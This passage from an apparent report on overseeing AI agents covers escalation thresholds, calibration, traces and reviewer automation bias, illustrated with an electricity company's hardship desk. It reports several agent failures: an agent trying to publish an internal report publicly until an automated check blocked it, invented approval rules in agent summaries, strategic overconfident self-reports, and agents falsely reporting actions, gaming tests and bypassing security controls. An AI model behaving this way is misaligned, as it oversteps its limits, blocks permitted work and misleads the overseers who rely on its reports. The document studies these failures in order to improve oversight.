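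Rollback also has time limits. Neon, which supplies databases for Replit's apps, typically keeps the history needed for a rollback for up to seven days. That would not help a family that falls behind on a wrong plan three months later.

When people find errors quickly, undoing them can save more than requiring approval beforehand. Suppose the hardship desk lets all 1,000 plans take effect and sends each customer a clear summary with a number to call. Within a week, customers report 30 of the 50 wrong plans, each of which has cost $50 so far and would have cost $500 if left uncorrected. Correcting them saves 30 × $450 = $13,500, before the cost of answering the calls. An employee who catches 20 wrong plans before they take effect saves $10,000, before the cost of reading all 1,000. But if customers reported only ten of the errors, undoing them would save $4,500.

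Another option is to delay the action. The company could send customers their proposed plans and wait 24 hours before entering them in the billing system. This gives people time to object, but has little value if nobody looks at the plan during the wait. A delay can also harm a customer who needs a plan today to avoid losing their electricity.

A staging copy is a duplicate of the live system where the agent can make changes without affecting anyone. The hardship agent could enter a day's plans in a copy of the billing system, and an employee could then review all the changes together. The employee would notice if 1,000 customers had lost the same discount, a pattern that no single request would show, but could still easily miss one household's wrong instalment.

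Staging copies take work to maintain. A customer may pay a bill while the changes are waiting, so the software has to check that each account is still the same before applying them. Anthropic notes that sandboxes, which also isolate an agent's work, need new configuration for every capability the agent gains. DAPLab's *StateFork* (2026), a tool from Columbia University, is designed to reduce this work by giving developers one set of commands for saving and restoring an agent's environment across several kinds of sandbox.

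### Harms that nobody can undo

Restoring a database can't take back information that has left the organisation. Anthropic says that when its agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked the attempt. If the report had gone online, someone could have deleted the page but not the copies that other people had already made. On Anthropic's scale of harm, leaking a company's entire source code scores the maximum of 10, while overwriting a temporary file scores 0.

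Messages are similar. If the electricity company sends a letter wrongly threatening to cut off a customer's supply, it can send a correction, but the customer may already have acted on the first letter. Payments fall in between, because a company can ask for its money back, but the recipient may have spent it or disappeared.

The company also can't reverse what happens to people before it corrects a mistake. A household without power for two days may lose the food in its freezer, and someone who depends on electrical medical equipment could die. Smaller errors can have lasting effects too. A customer who can afford $60 a month might take out an expensive loan to pay a $90 instalment. The company can refund the extra $30, but the customer still owes the lender.

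An action can be reversible at first and irreversible later. For example, a wrong payment plan is easy to correct until a household pays the first instalment or borrows money to pay it. If a company relies on random checks to find wrong plans, it should finish the checks before the first instalment is due.

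## When the agent should stop and ask

An agent that stops before a doubtful step can prevent irreversible harm without anyone having to watch the agent. This works only if the agent stops in the right cases.

### The escalation threshold

Suppose the hardship agent has drafted a payment plan that is right with probability *p*, and an employee deciding the case from the customer's file would be right with probability *h*. An error causes a loss of *L*, and asking causes a loss of *k*, mostly in the employee's time.

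If the agent acts, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it asks, the expected cost is *k* + (1 − *h*)*L*, because employees make mistakes too. Asking is cheaper when *k* + (1 − *h*)*L* < (1 − *p*)*L*, which simplifies to

*p* < *h* − *k*/*L*.

With *h* = 97 per cent, *k* = $5 and *L* = $500, the threshold is 0.97 − 0.01, or 96 per cent. If an error costs only $20, the threshold is 0.97 − 0.25, or 72 per cent. An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time should therefore ask when an error costs $500 and act when it costs $20. A larger *L* raises the threshold towards *h* but never past it, so on grounds of accuracy alone, an agent that is more accurate than the employee on a case has no reason to ask.

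In the earlier example, the agent was right on 98.75 per cent of the 800 routine requests and 80 per cent of the 200 doubtful ones. It should act on the first group and ask about the second. Each doubtful request costs $100 on average if the agent acts and $20 if it asks, so asking saves $16,000 a day.

However, the agent has to estimate *p* accurately. Suppose it reports 98 per cent confidence in a group of plans but is right on only 90 per cent of them. Since 98 per cent is above the threshold, it acts without asking, at an expected loss of $50 per plan, when asking would have cost $20. An underconfident agent wastes money by asking too often. If it reports 90 per cent confidence but is right 99 per cent of the time, it spends $20 on asking to avoid an expected loss of $5.

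### Earlier versions of the rule

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces research on classifiers that can decline to answer back to work by Chow in 1970. If declining is always a fraction *c* as bad as an error, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 1 − *c* confident. The same threshold applies when an agent escalates to a person who is never wrong.

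In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz applied similar reasoning to office software. Microsoft's LookOut prototype read the email a user had opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

The best choice depends on how much each option is worth to a user who wants the appointment and to one who doesn't. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, doing nothing is worth 0.4 to the first user and 1 to the second, asking is worth 0.8 and 0.7, and acting is worth 1 and 0. Asking has the highest expected value when the probability that the user wants the appointment is between 43 and 78 per cent. Below that range LookOut should do nothing, and above it LookOut should act.

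These thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted appointment window is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so the software should be surer before it opens one. Horvitz also found that people wanted more time with longer messages before they accepted help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it.

LookOut asked users about their own wishes, on which they were the authority. An employee deciding a stranger's payment plan, by contrast, can be wrong, and more often on some cases than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) accounted for this in *Predict Responsibly* with a method they called learning to defer. In their example, a model is bad at detecting a skin cancer that lacks pigment, but the doctor is worse, so the model should make the decision despite its low confidence. They proved that the older approach is a special case of theirs, in which the person does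 equally well on every case. They also noted that if the doctor is biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should defer less often on that group.

Mozannar and Sontag showed that when all errors are equally bad and asking carries no penalty, a model should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on that case. Subtracting a penalty for asking gives *h* − *k*/*L* again, but *h* now varies from case to case. Their method learns from records of an expert's past decisions. It adds "defer" to the model's possible answers and rewards that answer in training on cases the expert got right.

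They also recommend training the model and the deferral rule together. A simple model trained alone may perform badly on every kind of case because it has to cover them all. If it is trained with the deferral rule, it can specialise in the cases the expert finds hard.

Later work covers choosing between several experts (*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, 2022) and deferring to an expert whose accuracy changes over time (*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, 2026). Both matter at the hardship desk. If fatigue lowers an employee's accuracy from 97 to 85 per cent by late afternoon, the threshold for asking that employee falls from 96 to 84 per cent, and the company would do better to send the cases to a rested colleague.

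### How language models decide

A general-purpose language model that a company buys already has some tendency to escalate. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured this tendency in eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. They assumed the person is always right, so their threshold is 1 − *k*/*L*.

The models predicted whether hotel guests would keep their bookings, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether people had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer had rated higher. A fifth task, about whom a self-driving car should save, was a side check. The models given this task escalated between 68 and 100 per cent of the dilemmas.

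In each test, the model first made a prediction, usually with a hint about how reliable that prediction was (for example, that 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan). It then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate.

The hints let the researchers plot how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. They fitted a straight line to each model's results to find the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. This implicit threshold was 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 91 per cent for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For Qwen3.5, the smaller model had the lower threshold, at 56 per cent compared with 81 per cent. Two models had thresholds above 100 per cent, so the fitted line predicted that they would usually escalate even at 100 per cent accuracy.

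None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the models had not been told how to weigh errors against escalations. But a company that switched models could see its number of escalations change greatly, even with the same instructions.

The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by removing the hints and finding which stated accuracy had produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition (66 per cent). GPT-5-mini's estimate was close to its true accuracy on average (80 per cent against 78), but was as much as 38 percentage points too low on some loans and 27 too high on some comments. The measure is indirect, since a model may also escalate more without a hint simply because it has less information.

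The researchers then tried to correct the behaviour of two models. They told the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, and let them reason for longer. Under that ratio, a model should act only if its answer is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
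|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples was more effective. The examples, drawn from three tasks with cost ratios from 2 to 50, showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly at least 98.3 per cent of the time on every task, including 100 per cent on the film task, which was not in its training. It also handled new descriptions of the costs.

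But without the hint, the model made up an accuracy, typically between 75 and 85 per cent, and its score on the hotel and loan tasks fell to about 84 per cent. At a cost ratio of 4, where the exact accuracy matters more, the score fell to between 48 and 68 per cent. The training taught the model to apply the rule but not to estimate *p*, which a company would still have to supply.

### Estimating the agent's accuracy

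The agent's own confidence is the easiest estimate to get, but models that report the same confidence can differ in accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models a quiz about reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reported an average confidence of about 98 per cent, but Sol was right 97 per cent of the time and Gemini 84 per cent.

Agents are also poor judges of longer pieces of work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had three models attempt 100 software tasks and then estimate the chance that each finished solution was correct. The models' average estimates were between 61 and 77 per cent, while their true success rates were between 22 and 35 per cent. The models were less overconfident when asked to look for bugs before estimating.

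A company can correct such estimates using past cases. If only 90 per cent of the plans the agent rated at 98 per cent were right, the software can treat a reported 98 as 90. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model answered a legal question about domestic violence incorrectly but reported 90 per cent confidence. The correction lowered this to 69.6 per cent, just under the threshold of 70.2, so the system deferred the question.

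This correction fixes the average but can't separate good plans from bad ones. Suppose the hardship agent reported 95 per cent for every request. It would be perfectly calibrated, since it gets 950 of 1,000 right. But 95 is below the threshold, so it would ask about every request, at a cost of $20,000 a day. An agent that could tell the 200 doubtful requests from the rest would cut the cost to $9,000. The coding agents had little of this ability. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, they would have rated the correct one higher only 51 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

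An agent may also report its confidence strategically. *The Confidence Game* (2026) tested a language model that had access to its true chance of being right, in a game where its report could affect its payoff. The model reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks where its true chance was low. The hardship desk could rely less on such reports by estimating *p* from the file, for example from how often the agent has been wrong on files with two employers or a missing payslip.

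### Asking too little

Agents often guess when they should ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured several necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task, for example, asked about "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could ask a simulated colleague who knew the answers.

Four leading models of early 2026 solved 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the facts, but only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to work out what to ask. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61 per cent of the missing facts and GPT-5.3-Codex 14 per cent. The fall in success somewhat exaggerates the problem, because an agent fails a task if it misses a single fact. An agent with a 61 per cent chance of obtaining each of four missing facts would obtain all four only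 14 per cent of the time.

Collecting all the questions at the start would not solve this. When Claude could read only the task description, it obtained 11 per cent of the missing facts, because most gaps appeared only when it explored the database. The hardship agent also needs to be able to stop and ask halfway through, for example when it opens an account and finds that a second person is responsible for the bill.

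Newer models still rarely ask for clarification. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, users tended to leave requirements unstated when they wanted information. GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0 per cent of these cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent. No other model asked in more than 5 per cent.

Training can make agents better at deciding when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asked about 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84 per cent of all cases, vague and clear. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise agents' success rate by about 15 percentage points when the goal is unclear and 8 points when the context is unclear, but would do little to stop them from violating constraints. A company would still need approval gates and access limits to guard against those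 violations.

### Asking too much

Needless questions take up time and add to approval fatigue. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested limits on how many questions an agent could ask, using eight models and simulated customers. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. Limits of one, two and three questions reduced the burden on the customer by 73, 52 and 36 per cent respectively, and the agents kept 86 to 94 per cent of their task score.

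That second figure overstates how well the limits worked, because the agents earned much of their score without asking anything. Under the limits, they kept 49, 71 and 80 per cent of the improvement that came from asking. Just telling them to ask sparingly reduced the burden by only 16 per cent.

Asking more questions did not necessarily lead to better results. On telecoms problems, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and scored 5.5 points higher than it did without asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9 points.

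A fixed limit on questions suits online shopping better than the hardship desk. The agents in this experiment carried on without an answer once they had used up their questions. An agent that needs to know whether a customer depends on electrical medical equipment should ask and wait for the answer, however many questions it has already asked.

Some needless requests for approval arise because an agent's own summary of its work can imply a rule that nobody set. Agents that work for a long time run out of room for their history, so they write a summary and continue from that. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) compared such summaries with a record of what each agent was allowed to do. In one case, an agent was free to publish a draft on an internal wiki, but it wrote: "Next steps: request approval to publish the draft on internal-wiki." When it continued from this summary,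 it asked for approval in all four runs. With neutral text in place of that sentence, the agent asked in one of four runs.

In new tests of two small models, invented restrictions like this appeared in 1.2 per cent of one model's summaries and 2.4 per cent of the other's. Many seemed to start before the summary, when the agent speculated that an action might need approval. Chu suspected a vague line in the agents' instructions, "Some actions need approval", and replaced it with one saying that an action needs approval only where the rules or the user's request call for it.

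On the tasks used to develop the study, the new sentence reduced needless requests for approval from 278 to 112 in 1,920 runs, while necessary ones barely changed, from 1,030 to 1,015. The share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 5.0 to 1.8 per cent. On a separate set of tasks, that share fell from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent, and the number of necessary requests again barely changed.

This is good evidence for the new wording but weaker evidence that the summaries cause needless requests. In the main planned test on new tasks, removing the invented restrictions from the summaries did not clearly change how often the agents asked. The new wording worked when the rules or the request named every required approval. But if the electricity company forgot to write down that a manager must approve refunds above $1,000, the new wording could lead its agent to pay such a refund without asking.

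Summaries can also contain the opposite error. Some described an approval as still valid after someone had withdrawn it, and agents that continued from these summaries sometimes acted without permission. It would be safer for the harness to keep its own record of approvals and check each action against it.

### What a request should contain

A request should give the person a choice they can make, the evidence for it, a deadline, and the default if nobody answers by then. For the hardship desk, it might read: "Should this customer pay $60 a month for 15 months or $90 a month for 10? The March payslip shows $1,900 and the April one $1,250, and I can't tell whether the drop is permanent. If nobody answers by 3 p.m. on Thursday, the current plan stays in place and the account remains protected from disconnection."

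How the agent presents the choice affects *h*. The 96 per cent threshold was based on an employee working out the answer from the file. If the agent asks only "Approve $90?", the employee may respond like the quick reader in the earlier example, who would raise accuracy on the doubtful requests from 80 to only 86.4 per cent. Each request would then cost an average of $69, including $1 for the reading, compared with $20 for a full decision.

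A question is worth asking only if the answer is necessary, the agent can't look it up, and the person can supply it. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators compare pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. A score of the questions' worth predicted which conversation seemed more tiring in 73.6 per cent of the judgements, while question length predicted this little better than chance. An agent therefore shouldn't leave out useful evidence just to keep a request short.

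Evidence about consequences is especially useful. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a display that showed the consequences reduced approvals of unsafe requests from 55.0 to 24.2 per cent, but also reduced approvals of legitimate ones from 91.7 to 85.8 per cent. Most of the improvement came from the added facts, since a plain chronological log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5 per cent. The difference between the log and the display could be due to chance.

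The agent should also keep questions about facts separate from requests for permission. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a system that does not treat a customer's reason for cancelling an order as consent to cancel it. It asks for confirmation separately, and each confirmation allows the action only once.

If nobody answers, the agent should default to whatever does the least harm. Often this means leaving things as they are, but a customer who is due to lose power tomorrow needs a temporary hold on the disconnection. Horvitz recommended that software do less when it is uncertain, but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. The hardship agent could place the hold, which is easy to reverse, and let an employee decide the instalment.

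The deadline for a reply should come before the delay does damage. The cost of asking, *k*, includes the cost of waiting. If a day's delay costs the customer $15 and staff time costs $5, *k* rises from $5 to $20 and the threshold falls from 96 to 93 per cent. If the deadline is close and the default would cause harm, the harness should pass the request to a second employee while there is still time to answer it.

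## What the reviewer is shown

A person who answers an agent's question or checks its finished work rarely sees the work directly. They usually rely on a trace, which is the record of steps, reasons and sources that the agent shows them. A trace helps them catch errors only if it looks different when the agent has made a mistake.

### What a trace contains

The trace in Magentic-UI, the Microsoft research prototype, is fairly typical. It lists the planned steps, describes each action and the reason for it, summarises groups of actions, and includes screenshots of the pages the agent visited. The hardship agent's trace for one customer might read: "Opened the account. Read the March and April payslips. Estimated spare income at $95 a month. Checked discounts. Proposed $90 a month for 10 months."

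The harness can record some of this automatically, such as which file the agent opened and what it entered in the billing system. The language model writes the rest, including the reasons and summaries. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that a model's explanation may not match the process that produced its answer. Even an accurate trace can mislead. For example, an agent that read only one of two discount lists could truthfully write "Checked discounts", and the reviewer might assume it had read both.

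Reviewers may judge an agent's trace by its style. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A language model can produce both even when its answer is wrong.

Suppose the trace looks convincing for 98 per cent of the hardship agent's sound plans and 90 per cent of its wrong ones. Before reading it, the employee should give a plan a 95 per cent chance of being sound. A convincing trace raises this to only

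(0.95 × 0.98) / (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 95.4 per cent.

If 99 per cent of sound plans and 20 per cent of wrong ones pass an arithmetic check, a pass would raise the probability that the plan is sound to 98.9 per cent. The employee may well find the trace more persuasive, but the check is far more informative.

Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies, with 731 people in all, in which explanations did so only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A link to the line of the payslip that shows $1,250 makes checking easy. A paragraph on the household's finances may not, because the employee would have to redo the estimate to check it.

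### Three studies of trace design

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied how people check Magentic-UI's work in three successive studies. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Together with the agent, they got 1 of 9 pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 recipe searches, and 10 of 12 calculations of the savings from annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the browser showed two. In 6 of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and made up an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. Nine of the 12 participants complained that the trace was wordy, repetitive or hard to follow.

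The researchers then built three shorter displays by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short text justifying the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying a museum membership would bring no guests. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct, and they could also open the full trace.

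| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23, so each differs from the next by three answers. Each display also had its own set of questions, and those for the specification may have been easier. The study is better evidence of why people missed errors. Six participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." The agent at the hardship desk also works as a good employee would, reading the payslips, estimating the spare income and checking for discounts. It does this for all 1,000 customers, including the 50 whose plans are wrong.

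When asked which display best supported checking, participants ranked the original full trace highest on average, ahead of the specification.

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement linked to the relevant text and screenshot, and a green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original. Half of the answers were wrong.

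Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one (*g* = −0.65). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so this improvement is uncertain. Overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent, a very small effect (*g* = 0.18). But when participants missed an error, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale (*g* = 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88).

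The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54 per cent) with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface only because participants wrongly rejected no correct answers, compared with two with the old one. Those who missed errors also became more confident. A reviewer who is wrong and confident has little reason to look again or ask a colleague.

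The ticks may be partly to blame, because they were based on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported in the trace that a requirement had been met, the interface showed a green tick. The study may also have understated the value of a better display, because participants could search the web and many did the task themselves. Several said they would not go to that trouble in everyday life.

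No display reliably showed reviewers what the agent had left out. One participant could check only particular facts and was "sort of trusting the model is doing this complete search."

### Errors that pass the checks

A silent error triggers no warning and passes the checks provided. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people find such errors in code. Each of their 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a set of automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained an error in the other two. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

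Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 misses (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had found the error, so a company can't use reviewers' confidence in place of a measured catch rate. It could measure that rate by planting known errors in the reviewer's queue.

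Most participants did try to check the code. The researchers traced how far they got on each task:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two errors without going through these stages. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Many participants ran generic tests or asked the agent to "check" its own code, which looks like verification but may not test the faulty part.

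Participants who knew the subject better fixed more of the silent errors. Beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. On this evidence, a company choosing reviewers for payment plans would do better to pick people who know household budgets and discounts than people who use agents a lot. However, only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced.

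Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, though apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50 per cent) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9 per cent) when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and the errors varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 per cent. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but they call it suggestive. If the effect is real, an employee at the hardship desk who spotted an absurd instalment would stop being suspicious long before the next error, because an average of 19 sound plans separate one wrong plan from the next.

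Participants improved from 28 per cent on the first three tasks to 51 per cent on the last three, after the researchers showed them how their first solutions had turned out. They checked about as often as before but recognised more of the errors. The feedback is a likely cause, although practice may have contributed, and one participant concluded that the questions contained traps.

Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when reviewers fixed an error and 5.8 when they missed one. The five-minute difference is a rough estimate of the time it takes to find and fix an error. Some of that time went on the repair, so the difference doesn't show that slower checking finds more errors.

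### Failures that users expect to miss

Programming tasks have a correct answer, but agents also fail in ways that checking the final result would not reveal. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents departing from what their users expected. They found 6,623 such failures and sorted them into 23 types in seven groups.

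| Group | Example | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Time and resources | The agent keeps running without making progress | 29.0% |
| Instructions and plans | It departs from a plan the user approved | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | It reports an action it never took | 17.3% |
| Limits of authority | It takes a consequential action without asking | 15.7% |
| Social norms | It sounds more certain than it should | 6.8% |
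| Exposure of information | It reveals one customer's details to another | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | It passes a test without doing the work | 1.9% |

These shares show what people post about, which may differ from what happens most often, so the researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each user read short scenarios about five types of failure and rated how serious and how noticeable the failures would be. Users generally rated the more serious failures as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types). They rated bypassing a security control and exposing information as the most serious.

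The ratings are opinions about noticeability, and nobody measured how often users noticed the failures. Few respondents had seen the worst failures. Only 5 of 17 had seen an agent bypass a security control, and 1 of 14 had seen one expose information. Respondents also tended to rate failures as more serious and less noticeable when they had only imagined them, which could explain part of the correlation. Still, an agent usually bypasses a control out of the user's sight, while any user can see when it is flattering them.

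False reports of actions are a particular problem for traces and accounted for about a tenth of the failures on Reddit. In one case, an agent reported updating 15 files when it had not properly updated one of them. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary can't detect this. Mittal and colleagues recommend evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or a short replay. After the hardship agent enters a plan, the harness could read the new terms from the billing system and show the employee those instead of the agent's description.

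### Deciding before seeing the answer

If a plausible answer stops people from thinking, one remedy is a design that makes them think first. Such designs are called cognitive forcing functions. The term comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and a compulsory pause before a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early test of when to show people an AI's advice. In the study, 199 people saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI, which was right 75 per cent of the time, suggested a replacement and explained it. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

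When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation picked the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. Participants using the three forcing designs did so 27 per cent of the time, and those without any AI did so 49 per cent of the time. The forcing designs therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three designs did about equally well.

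Across all questions, however, forcing made no significant difference, with 57 per cent correct compared with 56 per cent. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that people did a few points worse with forcing when the AI was right. In the hardship desk's terms, both the catch rate and the wrong-override rate went up. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than those who don't.

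Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing may have made automation bias worse. The physicians in Chanda's study answered first but still gave up some correct answers for the model's wrong ones.

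*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on an AI's plans. In the study, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "proceed".

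People who identified assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and the exercise did not noticeably add to their mental load. But the improvement was statistically significant only compared with the what-if question, not with clicking "proceed". In the researchers' regression, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were lower after the assumptions exercise, at 0.45 times the odds with no exercise. These conflicting results are weak support for adding the exercise to an approval screen. Participants found the two exercises together more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly improve their accuracy.

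Forcing slows reviewers down by design. A 30-second wait on each of the hardship desk's 1,000 plans would add more than eight hours of staff time a day. A reviewer who decides first has to do the whole job, which costs $5 a case instead of $1 for a quick reading. The company could justify this more easily for the 200 doubtful requests.

Deciding first also lets the software compare the two answers for those requests. Suppose the employee is right on 97 per cent of the doubtful plans and the agent on 80 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. Exactly one of them would be wrong in about 44 of the 200 cases, and the employee could look at these again. Both would be wrong in only about one case. This benefit disappears if the employee adopts the agent's answer whenever the two differ, so a second look should start from the documents.

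### Warnings about particular cases

Another approach is to show the agent's answer immediately but warn the reviewer when it is doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of this approach with 72 physicians, all trained to use language models. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

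Half of the physicians also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100 per cent, and green only at 100 per cent.

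Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covered all of their reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 points in the earlier trial of 44 physicians, although the two trials compared different things.

This trial is the best evidence here that a change to the screen can improve decisions as well as confidence. The coloured light takes the reviewer only a second to read. But the interval is wide, so the true benefit could be small. The trial also tested both cues together, so we can't tell how much the traffic light contributed, and we can't tell from an overall score how many of the planted errors each group caught.

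Half of the recommendations in this trial were wrong, which made warnings unusually useful. Suppose a warning light turns red for 80 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of correct ones. If half of all answers are wrong, 89 per cent of red lights are justified. At the hardship desk, where 50 of 1,000 plans are wrong, the light would turn red for 40 wrong plans and 95 sound ones, so only 30 per cent of the warnings would be justified. Employees might start to ignore them, or stop checking plans with a green light, including the other 10 wrong ones. The checking models can also make the same mistake as the model they check, especially when one of them is a version of that model, as in this trial.

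*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial in ordinary clinics, gives some idea of how people treat warnings at work. A language model read clinicians' notes and raised a red alert when it classified something as incorrect or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the model's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 per cent. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions justified in only 28.4 per cent of cases.

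Here the model was checking a person, and people may defend their own work more than an agent's. But the result suggests that people often only partly change their decisions, even when a warning is sound. A specific warning, such as "the April payslip is $650 lower than the March one", may work better than a colour because the employee can check it in a few seconds.

### Independent tests and written requirements

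Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues recognised an error in 30 of 35 tasks once they had evidence that exposed it. Their main difficulty was producing that evidence. It may therefore help to give reviewers the right test instead of asking them to be more vigilant, although the study did not try this.

The test has to be independent of the agent's work. An agent that omits refunds from a program may also omit them from the tests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also notes that experienced developers assume code is correct if it passes its tests, so a weak test can be worse than none. A display should state what a test covered and what it left out. "Instalment is below the maximum: passed. Discounts: not tested" is more useful than a single green tick.

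Writing a good test takes time, but for repetitive work a company only has to write it once. Someone at the electricity company could list every discount and who qualifies for it, and software could then compare each plan with the customer's record. If 20 of the day's 50 errors were missing discounts and the test found 15 of them, it would save $7,500 a day. The employee would also not have to spot those omissions. The test would not catch a discount missing from the list or help a customer whose record is out of date.

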